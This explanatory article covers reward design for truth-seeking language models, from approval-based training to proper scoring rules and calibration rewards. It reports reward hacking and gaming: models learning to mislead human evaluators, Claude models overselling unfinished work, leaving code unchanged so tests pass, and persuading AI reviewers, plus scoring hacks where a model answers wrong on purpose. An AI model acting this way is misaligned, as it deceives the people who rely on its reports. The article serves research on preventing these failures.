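# Training AI systems to investigate rather than persuade: which rewards work and how they are gamed

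## Why training on approval rewards persuasion, and what truth-seeking asks beyond honesty

A language model first learns to predict text, and in the process absorbs much of what people have written, both right and wrong. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more common. The score is called the reward. In the best-known form of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from human approval. People compare answers or mark them good or bad, and the model learns to produce what they liked.

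Training on approval rewards answers that look right to the people judging them. This is a reasonable place to start, since people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, and the answers that look right to them are usually right when they can check. When they can't check, an answer may look right and still be wrong, and training then favours looking right over being right. Some researchers therefore study whether developers can make inquiry itself the target, by rewarding a model for working out what is true.

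### Honest, truthful, truth-seeking

The post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, uses an imaginary case to distinguish truth-seeking from honesty. In 1543, just after Copernicus publishes his heliocentric theory, someone asks a chatbot trained on vast amounts of church text whether the theory is right.

A dishonest chatbot thinks heliocentrism is probably correct but says it is false, because the user is a clergyman who would be angry to hear otherwise. An honest but incurious chatbot believes heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so. A truth-seeking chatbot notices the same contradiction but trusts astronomical observation more than the Pope on this question. It reasons that heliocentrism explains past data better (historians might dispute this for 1543, but the example still works), and answers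 that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

The dishonest chatbot and the incurious one give word-for-word the same answer, so someone who scores only the final text cannot tell them apart. A judge at the time might well have preferred their answer to the hesitant one.

Truth-seeking goes beyond honesty, which only requires saying what one believes. It means working to find out what is true, including by testing one's own prior beliefs. The post similarly defines it as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs that training left in its parameters. This definition doesn't specify when a model should challenge those beliefs, and it can't do so every time. Adding "when the change is towards the truth" would require defining "truth", which is manageable in mathematics but much harder in philosophy. The post therefore describes truth-seeking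 through seven ways of failing at it, including confirmation bias, and proposes a measure for each.

An earlier and weaker target comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
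- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Evans and colleagues nonetheless advise against enforcing honesty alone. To check honesty, an evaluator has to know what a system believes, and for many systems it is unclear what that would mean. Also, if training rewards a falsehood and penalises any statement that contradicts the system's beliefs, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion, and note that a developer could also induce it on purpose.

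Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard doesn't demand perfect truthfulness, because nobody knows everything that is true. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system had, how well the AI of the day understood the subject, and what standards of evidence the field uses, but not on the system's motive.

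The incurious chatbot of 1543 arguably passes this test, since a defender could say that its flat denial was not negligent given its library and the epistemic standards around it. The test sets a minimum standard for what a system asserts, but it almost always leaves the system free to stay silent and does not require it to investigate. Truthful, honest and undeluded all describe how statements, beliefs and the world match at one moment, whereas truth-seeking concerns how beliefs change. A reward for truth-seeking therefore has to cover the work that comes before the statement.

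### How a reward changes a model

Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one. When the model is rewarded for the outputs it chooses, it is called the *policy*. Training changes the model's internal numbers to raise the average reward of its outputs, regardless of why those outputs scored well.

The *judge* is the human or model whose verdict becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people give the original verdicts, but people are slow, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate those verdicts and score the policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge gives the original verdicts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the verdict with a check against *ground truth*, the correct answer or actual outcome known independently of any judge.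 For example, the check might be whether a program passes its tests or whether a number matches the answer key.

A designer also has to choose what to score. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or forecast, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful derivation. A *process reward* is given for individual steps of the work, so somebody has to be able to tell a good step from one that merely reads well.

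GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, is the easiest place to see how scores change the model. It has the policy attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and, in the usual version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This number is the attempt's advantage, which determines how much more likely the update makes such an attempt, or how much less likely if the advantage is negative.

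This example shows four attempts at one question, with invented scores between 0 and 1. A judge gives the scores on the left, and an answer key gives those on the right.

| Attempt | Judge's score | Advantage | Answer key's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a fabricated quotation | 0.9 | +1.60 | 0 | −1 |
| Right, stated briefly | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Right, with a doubt admitted | 0.5 | −0.53 | 1 | +1 |
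| Wrong, and contradicts itself | 0.4 | −1.07 | 0 | −1 |

The judge correctly ranks both right answers above the clumsy wrong one, but it misses the fabricated quotation. One such miss is enough to affect training, because the algorithm reinforces any answer that scores above the group average. After the update, the policy fabricates a little more often and admits doubt a little less often. Over many thousands of questions, it learns to make the errors the judge doesn't catch. This is called *reward hacking*, which means earning more reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure.

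Scoring against the answer key pushes the policy in the right direction, but it gives no extra reward for the admitted doubt, even if the doubt was well founded. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. Many questions that call for inquiry also have no answer key, as was the case for heliocentrism in 1543.

### Approval without accuracy

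A little arithmetic shows how approval and truth come apart. Let *p* be the share of a policy's answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, the false positive rate. The approval rate is then

approval = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the policy answers correctly half the time (*p* = 0.5), and the judge approves 80% of correct answers (*t* = 0.8) and 40% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.4). The judge then approves 60% of all answers. If the policy learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that *f* rises to 0.65, approval climbs to 72.5% while accuracy stays at 50%. To reach the same approval through accuracy alone, with *f* still at 0.4, the policy would have to answer about 81% of questions correctly. Training takes whichever route is easier to learn, and on hard questions that may well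 be persuasion.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a rise in *f* of about that size in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, based on an experiment with human evaluators. They trained two small models of that period on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They ran this task with two reward models, a task-specific one built from human verdicts on such arguments and a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise.

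They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten minutes for each program, and correct verdicts earned a bonus. Human approval rose in all three settings, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely moved. The evaluators got worse at their job:

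| Setting | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People who cite the paper usually quote two figures from its abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage-point increases in the false positive rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The overall error rate rose less, by 7 to 16 points.

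The result came from changes in the model's outputs, not from less effort by the evaluators. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence was relevant and the arguments were internally consistent. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones now passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

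This result does not prove that ordinary training on human feedback teaches deception, though many later papers cite it as proof. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the effect. In the question task, the reward model was never given the story the question was about, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, not for being correct. The policy was given the story cut to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), though the average passage has about 5,000. An AI model estimated that 86 to 88% of the cut stories lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

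Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer base model and giving both the policy and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. Their rerun has gaps too, since it covers only one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators. When they truncated the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so truncation can't be the whole cause. The original study's first author replied that truncating the story was deliberate, because judges in earlier experiments had not had all of it either. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training.

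For someone designing a reward, the dispute is more useful than the original headline finding. When the policy could not find out the answer and the judge could not check it, training made the policy more persuasive but no more accurate. Being right became a good way to earn approval once both could read the story. It therefore matters how often real training resembles the broken setup, where the judge cannot see the evidence needed to evaluate an answer. This is probably common on long, hard tasks.

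### Apparent success in current models

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described what this may look like in models that people use every day. His *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since superseded. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they often cheated and did not make this clear in their write-ups. In one case he asked a model to convert a program to a different style of execution. It added new versions of most functions, left the program running on the old ones, and called this an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed.

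These models seldom lied outright. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, a model would typically say at once that it had not. It would have done well on a narrow honesty test that compares answers to direct questions with the facts. Greenblatt also reports, with less confidence, that the models tended to avoid checks that might expose flaws in their own work. They ran many narrow tests that were sure to pass and few that covered the whole program from end to end. He guesses that failed tests had coincided with poor reward in training. If so, training had taught the models to avoid looking for their own mistakes.

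He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". His broader account, which he marks as speculative, is that models have a fairly general drive to appear to have done well, and that this drive probably comes more from "subconscious" heuristics than from any deliberate aim. He expects, but has not shown, that the main cause is flawed grading of hard-to-check tasks. He also speculates about Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, based on Anthropic's published documents. The observations are firmer, but they come from one heavy user whose tasks were unusually difficult, and he gives few figures for how often the problems occur. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and thought it very likely that similar ones would persist where even experts disagree about what good work is. In another Redwood Research post, from November 2026, Mallen, Deeb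 and Greenblatt argued that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so increases their score.

Greenblatt often had a second AI review the first one's work. This helped, but the write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated looked better even though they achieved less. This bears directly on RLAIF, because an AI judge that reads the policy's own account of its work can be persuaded much as a person can. Debate, a training game in which two models argue before a judge, leads to its own forms of judge hacking.

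### Four questions to put to any reward

The safer way to evaluate a reward is to work out from its formula what a policy very good at scoring would do. Designers tend instead to picture the behaviour they hope for and check that the reward favours it. When the reward is a judge's approval, the highest-scoring policy gives whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept. That answer is right only to the extent that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

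Another test is whether a reward encourages the model to investigate or only to report what it believes. A reward that compares statements with beliefs would give the incurious chatbot of 1543 a full score, although the chatbot never looked at an observation. If looking takes effort and might turn up something awkward, a policy rewarded only for accurate reporting may score better by not looking.

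Rewards also differ in where the correct answer comes from and when it must be available. RLVR uses an answer key prepared before training starts, while approval relies on the judge knowing the truth at the moment of scoring. The trouble with the story questions began with a reward model that had no access to the story. A reward can work with less than a full answer, but some part of the training setup must have access to the facts, and the designer should be able to say which part.

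The last question is what the easiest way to earn the same reward would be. Evans and colleagues point out that a system with no beliefs that says nothing is trivially truthful, honest and undeluded. In the 2024 experiment, the easiest way to earn the programming reward was to write a program that passed the two simplest tests. With a grader who skims a long report, it may be to list completed items with a tick beside each.

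## Scoring stated probabilities so that the honest report earns most

Grading against an answer key separates right answers from wrong ones but gives no credit for well-founded doubt. A designer can change that by asking the model to state how likely its answer is to be right and basing the reward partly on that number. If the formula for the reward is badly chosen, the model earns more by overstating or understating its confidence, and training will teach it to do so. Statisticians worked on this problem for human forecasters long before it arose with language models. The best-known formula comes from Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 as a way of checking weather forecasts.

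### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability based on the actual outcome. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who thinks an event has probability *p* can expect the best score by stating *p*. It is *strictly proper* if stating any other number gives a worse expected score.

Brier's score is (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *a* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is a loss, so lower is better. When a model rates its own answer, "the event" is that the answer is right. A forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* expects to lose

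*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change the term *p*(1 − *p*), because it doesn't depend on the stated number. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The honest report is therefore the only best one, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

Suppose the true belief is 0.7. The table gives the expected loss for three possible reports under the Brier score and under a rule that looks just as sensible, the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

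| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, the forecaster expects the smallest penalty when it reports the probability it actually believes. If the penalty is the absolute difference, without squaring, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty in whichever outcome it thinks is more likely.

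The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so here higher is better and the maximum is 0. A forecaster who states 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who is certain of something false gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score.

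Evans and colleagues objected to enforcing honesty alone partly because an evaluator would have to know what a system believes. A proper scoring rule avoids this difficulty because the evaluator needs only the stated probability and the outcome. The incentive leads the model to report what it believes, provided that training pushes it towards the highest expected score.

### Calibration and how to measure it

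A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten, by stated probability, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that came true. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more forecasts. An ECE of 0.37 means stated confidence is off by about 37 percentage points on average.

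A model can easily get a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

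### A reward for being right and for knowing it

The standard reward in RLVR, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, does not penalize wrong guesses. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks have the same flaw, and that models are worse calibrated after their later training stages than before, even where accuracy improves.

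*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simple fix called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is the correctness score minus the Brier loss. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². With full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, while any answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

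It isn't obvious that this adds up to a good incentive. The model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it might prefer an answer that is certain to be wrong, state zero confidence, and collect a perfect calibration score. To see why it shouldn't, take an honest answer with chance *p* of being right. The correctness part is worth *p* on average. The honest report brings an expected Brier loss of *p*(1 − *p*). The difference is

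*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This expected reward rises with *p* from 0 to 1, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more, and any answer with some chance of being right beats sabotage, which earns 0. But the gains are smaller when *p* is low. Improving from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while improving from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. Under plain right-or-wrong scoring, each step would add 0.10. RLCR therefore gives a model rather little incentive to try on the hardest questions.

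*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives an identity that expresses the RLCR reward in terms of a user's decisions. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold *t*. Acting scores 1 − *t* if the answer is right and −*t* if it is wrong, and not acting scores 0. The RLCR reward equals twice the sum of these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If a model's actual confidence is 0.7 but it states 0.9, the user also acts at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where acting loses on average. If it states 0.5, the user doesn't act at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where acting would have gained on average.

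### When a proper rule pays for wrong answers

Like the Brier score, the log score is proper, but adding it to a correctness reward can make deliberately wrong answers score higher than honest attempts. If an answer has an even chance of being right, its expected correctness reward is 0.5 and honest reporting gives a log score of ln 0.5, or −0.69, for a total of about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets no correctness reward, but its log score is ln 1, so its total is 0. Failing on purpose gives the higher total on every question where the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

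Log penalties have no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can outweigh them at every stated confidence. Damani and colleagues prove more generally that a proper scoring rule works in this kind of reward if the correctness bonus is at least as large as the maximum amount by which the loss for a right answer can exceed the loss for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, that difference is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough.

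In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, with confidence 0. The log-trained model learned to answer −1 nearly every time, so it ended with zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The Brier-trained model kept trying to predict the next draw and was right 34.4% of the time. Because the prompt explicitly offered the −1 option, the task shows that this hack exists but gives little evidence of how readily a model would discover it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-trained model didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier-trained model.

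Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find the hack on ordinary datasets, in a selective form where the model gives up on some questions and not on others. Their theory covers any reward that pays *f*(*q*) for a right answer and *g*(*q*) for a wrong one. They call such a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

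- a right answer earns more, and a wrong one less, the more confidently the model gives it
- the honest confidence has the best expected reward
- the expected reward of an honest answer rises with its chance of being right.

If a reward is already proper and its incentives point in the right direction, the remaining check is whether a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one as stated confidence approaches zero. RLCR just passes, since both earn 0. If the designer doubles the weight on the Brier term, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Raising the calibration weight to get more honest numbers can therefore reward wrong answers. In experiments by Tan and colleagues,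 the non-hackable rewards resisted the hack.

Designers can still keep the log score's harshness towards confident errors. One reward listed by Tan and colleagues gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. It still penalises a near-certain wrong answer very heavily, but an honest answer at even odds now earns about 0.15 on average, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. They also arrange the safe rewards along a spectrum. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, others the reverse, and the trained models tended towards whichever error their reward penalised less. All of these rules have the same optimum, so this tendency comes from how they penalise mistakes before the model reaches it.

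### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that they altered to create uncertainty. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. They tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the needed paragraphs present, and on six other datasets that it hadn't trained on.

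| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. The model trained with ordinary RLVR stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 for almost every answer, and its AUROC of 0.50 means those confidences were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained only to predict correctness, came close to RLCR but requires running two models.

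Results on mathematics were similar, but the methods differed less. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR scored 72.7% against 72.9% for RLVR, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), so RLCR's main advantage over it here is that it needs less compute.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's error with or without the instructions.

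The RLCR model is still not well calibrated on unfamiliar material. Its average calibration error on the other datasets was 0.21, a big improvement on 0.46, but it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. These averages also include CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time. The RLVR model reports 85 to 100% confidence whatever the question, so it looked well calibrated there without having learned anything about its own reliability. The gain from RLCR also varies by model. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, it reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

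### Freezing the answer

Another way to keep a model from sabotaging its answers is to fix the answer before scoring the confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their model first writes an answer. They then treat that answer as fixed, ask for a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and train only on the confidence. The reward is the log score, clipped to keep it finite. It includes no bonus for correctness and needs none, because the model can no longer change its answer.

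The experiment used PPO to train Llama 3 8B, another small open model, on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. PPO is an older algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. Training reduced calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as intended. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations had slightly lower calibration error (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82).

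The training carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA the error barely changed, going from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

RLCR trains a model both to answer better and to judge its answers. Rewarding Doubt doesn't change the answers, so it is safer when they are already good but can't improve them. Damani and colleagues tested this trade-off by applying a pure Brier reward to a model already trained with RLVR. When the reward covered everything the model wrote, accuracy fell to zero, because the model got a perfect score by giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When the reward covered only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and calibration error was a respectable 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer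 and learning to judge answers may reinforce each other, though they didn't test this.

### Five proper rules on the same questions

In forecasting, the model gives a probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date. Because it doesn't choose the proposition, it can't score well by picking an answer it knows is wrong and giving it a probability near zero. A designer can therefore use the log score or any other proper rule without a correctness bonus. Under all of these rules, the model's expected score is highest when it reports the probability it believes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether it matters which one a developer picks.

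There is some reason to expect the choice of scoring rule to matter, because the rules penalize the same mistake differently. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to an event whose true chance is 5%. Under the Brier score, this error adds about 0.002 to the average penalty, roughly one-seventeenth of what saying 50% adds when the true chance is 70%. Under the log score, it adds 0.15, nearly twice as much as saying 50% for 70%. A model in training gets stronger corrections where its rule penalizes errors more, and training stops long before the model reaches the optimum that the rules share.

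Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, each with summaries of articles from before the forecast date. They varied only the reward, and tested on 965 other questions, with five forecasts each. They used the Brier, log and spherical scores and two "beta" rules. Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

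| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Average tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

Training with any of the five rules helped. Turtel and colleagues resampled the test questions and found a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.031 for the Brier-trained model's improvement over the untrained one, so luck with the questions doesn't explain the improvement. The Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one by 0.0005, which is negligible. The main comparison trained each model only once, from one random seed. When they repeated the Brier and log conditions with three seeds each, log came out ahead, with an average score of 0.1651 against 0.1662 for Brier, and runs of the same rule differed by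 more than the two averages did.

The calibration difference held up better. Over the three seeds, the log-trained models had an average calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained ones. A statistical breakdown of the errors also gave the same result in the repeat runs. By its estimates, the Brier-trained models drew more relevant information from the articles, and the log-trained models were less erratic from one forecast to the next. Turtel and colleagues think this could guide the choice of rule, because erratic forecasts matter less to someone who averages many of them than to someone who acts on a single one.

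The differences in length are harder to interpret. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much per forecast as the spherical one, although no rule was meant to reward length. The models therefore trained with unequal amounts of computation, and with one seed per rule, the difference in length could be chance. The study also covers only one model, one dataset and one set of training settings, which weren't tuned for each rule. Three of its authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the questions. The evidence supports using either Brier or log for forecasting and checking calibration afterwards, and it gives some reason to avoid Beta(8,8).

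### How GRPO can undo a proper rule

The proofs assume that training raises the expected reward. GRPO in its usual form doesn't quite do that, because it divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A small example shows the effect on a forecasting question, where all the attempts in a group share one outcome.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a model forecasts 0.7 in half its attempts and 0.9 in the other half. The reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecasts score better than the 0.7 forecasts (−0.01 versus −0.09). If it doesn't, they score much worse (−0.81 versus −0.49).

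| Advantage of saying 0.9 | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The overconfident forecast loses on average under a proper scoring rule, but it wins once GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread. The division doesn't change which attempt scores highest within a group, only how much each group counts. A bad miss produces a wide spread of rewards, so GRPO divides them by a large number, and the large penalty meant to keep the forecaster honest shrinks to the size of the small gain. The result is close to a majority vote, in which the more extreme forecast on the likelier side wins.

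Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered this effect and showed it in two experiments with the log score. The simpler one used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and a minimal model that picked a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with standard GRPO, the model output 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

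In both experiments accuracy was nearly the same either way, at about 75% for the artificial questions and 67 to 68% for the genes, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the fault. PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's spread, also gave well-calibrated models.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages that GRPO would assign under the Brier score, without training a model on it, and found the same bias towards overconfidence. In RLCR, attempts at one question can give different answers and so have different outcomes. But when all the attempts give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the same arithmetic applies. Damani and colleagues removed the division when they trained RLCR, and Turtel and colleagues removed it for all five of their rules, so their results show what proper rules can do without it. Standard GRPO keeps the division, so adding a Brier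 term to it may make a model overconfident instead of calibrated.

### Getting the number out of the model

Several papers from 2026 study how calibration training is limited by the range of confidences a model states. In RLCR the model writes its confidence as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model can therefore learn only from the confidence values that appear in its samples. If a model gives "95%" for almost every answer, training will rarely have a chance to reinforce "60%", even where "60%" would score better. This may partly explain why calibration-only training that started from an RLVR model did worse than RLCR, since nearly all of that model's stated confidences were already above 0.9.

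GRPO also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes. An attempt that reaches the right answer but states a confidence of 20% earns 0.36 under RLCR, which on a hard question may well be above the group average. The update then makes both the right answer and the misjudged "20%" more likely. Such errors should average out over enough samples, but they slow learning. The paper instead uses a differentiable readout to compute the confidence from the model's internal state, so training can adjust the number directly rather than relying on the model to sample a better one.

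Stated confidence can also match either the facts or the model's own uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) treats these as separate targets, because earlier work had found that improving one can harm the other. Its reward compares the confidence stated for each sentence with a reference value, and adds a Brier term for agreement with the facts and a correctness term to keep the answers from getting worse. A reward with good incentives can still be hard to train on. The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on this task often produced models that wrote gibberish at test time, despite a long search for better settings.

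### Honest ignorance

A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score for reporting what it believes, however it came to believe it. In the news questions used by Turtel and colleagues, 27.0% of the events in the training set happened. A forecaster that knew this figure and read no articles could answer "27%" to all 965 test questions. Since 28.5% of those events happened, its calibration error would be 0.015, lower than that of any of the trained models. Its Brier score would be about 0.204, worse than all of theirs, which reflects that it knows less. But 27% would still be its honest report, and the rule has no separate penalty for leaving the articles unread.

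In these experiments the model couldn't look anything up. The articles came with the question, and the model had no way to recover the missing HotpotQA paragraphs, so the best it could do was lower its confidence by the right amount. An agent with a search tool could have found the missing paragraph. If it didn't search and reported the same low confidence, it would earn the same reward as a model that couldn't search.

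## Making the score pay for finding out

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives an agent a better expected score if it looks for evidence before it reports, but the size of the improvement depends on the rule. If the improvement is smaller than what the agent loses by searching, the agent does best not to search.

### What a search is worth

The value of a piece of evidence under a scoring rule is the expected score after seeing it minus the expected score before. Suppose a forecaster puts an event at 50%, and one search would move that belief to 80% or 20% with equal chance. Reporting 50% without searching has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. After the search, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with either result, so the search is worth 0.09. If the penalty for searching is 0.10, the forecaster should skip the search and report 50%.

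A search improves the expected Brier score by the average squared change in belief, here 0.3², or 0.09. Weak evidence therefore adds little. A search that moves the belief from 50% to either 55% or 45% improves the expected score by 0.0025, one thirty-sixth as much.

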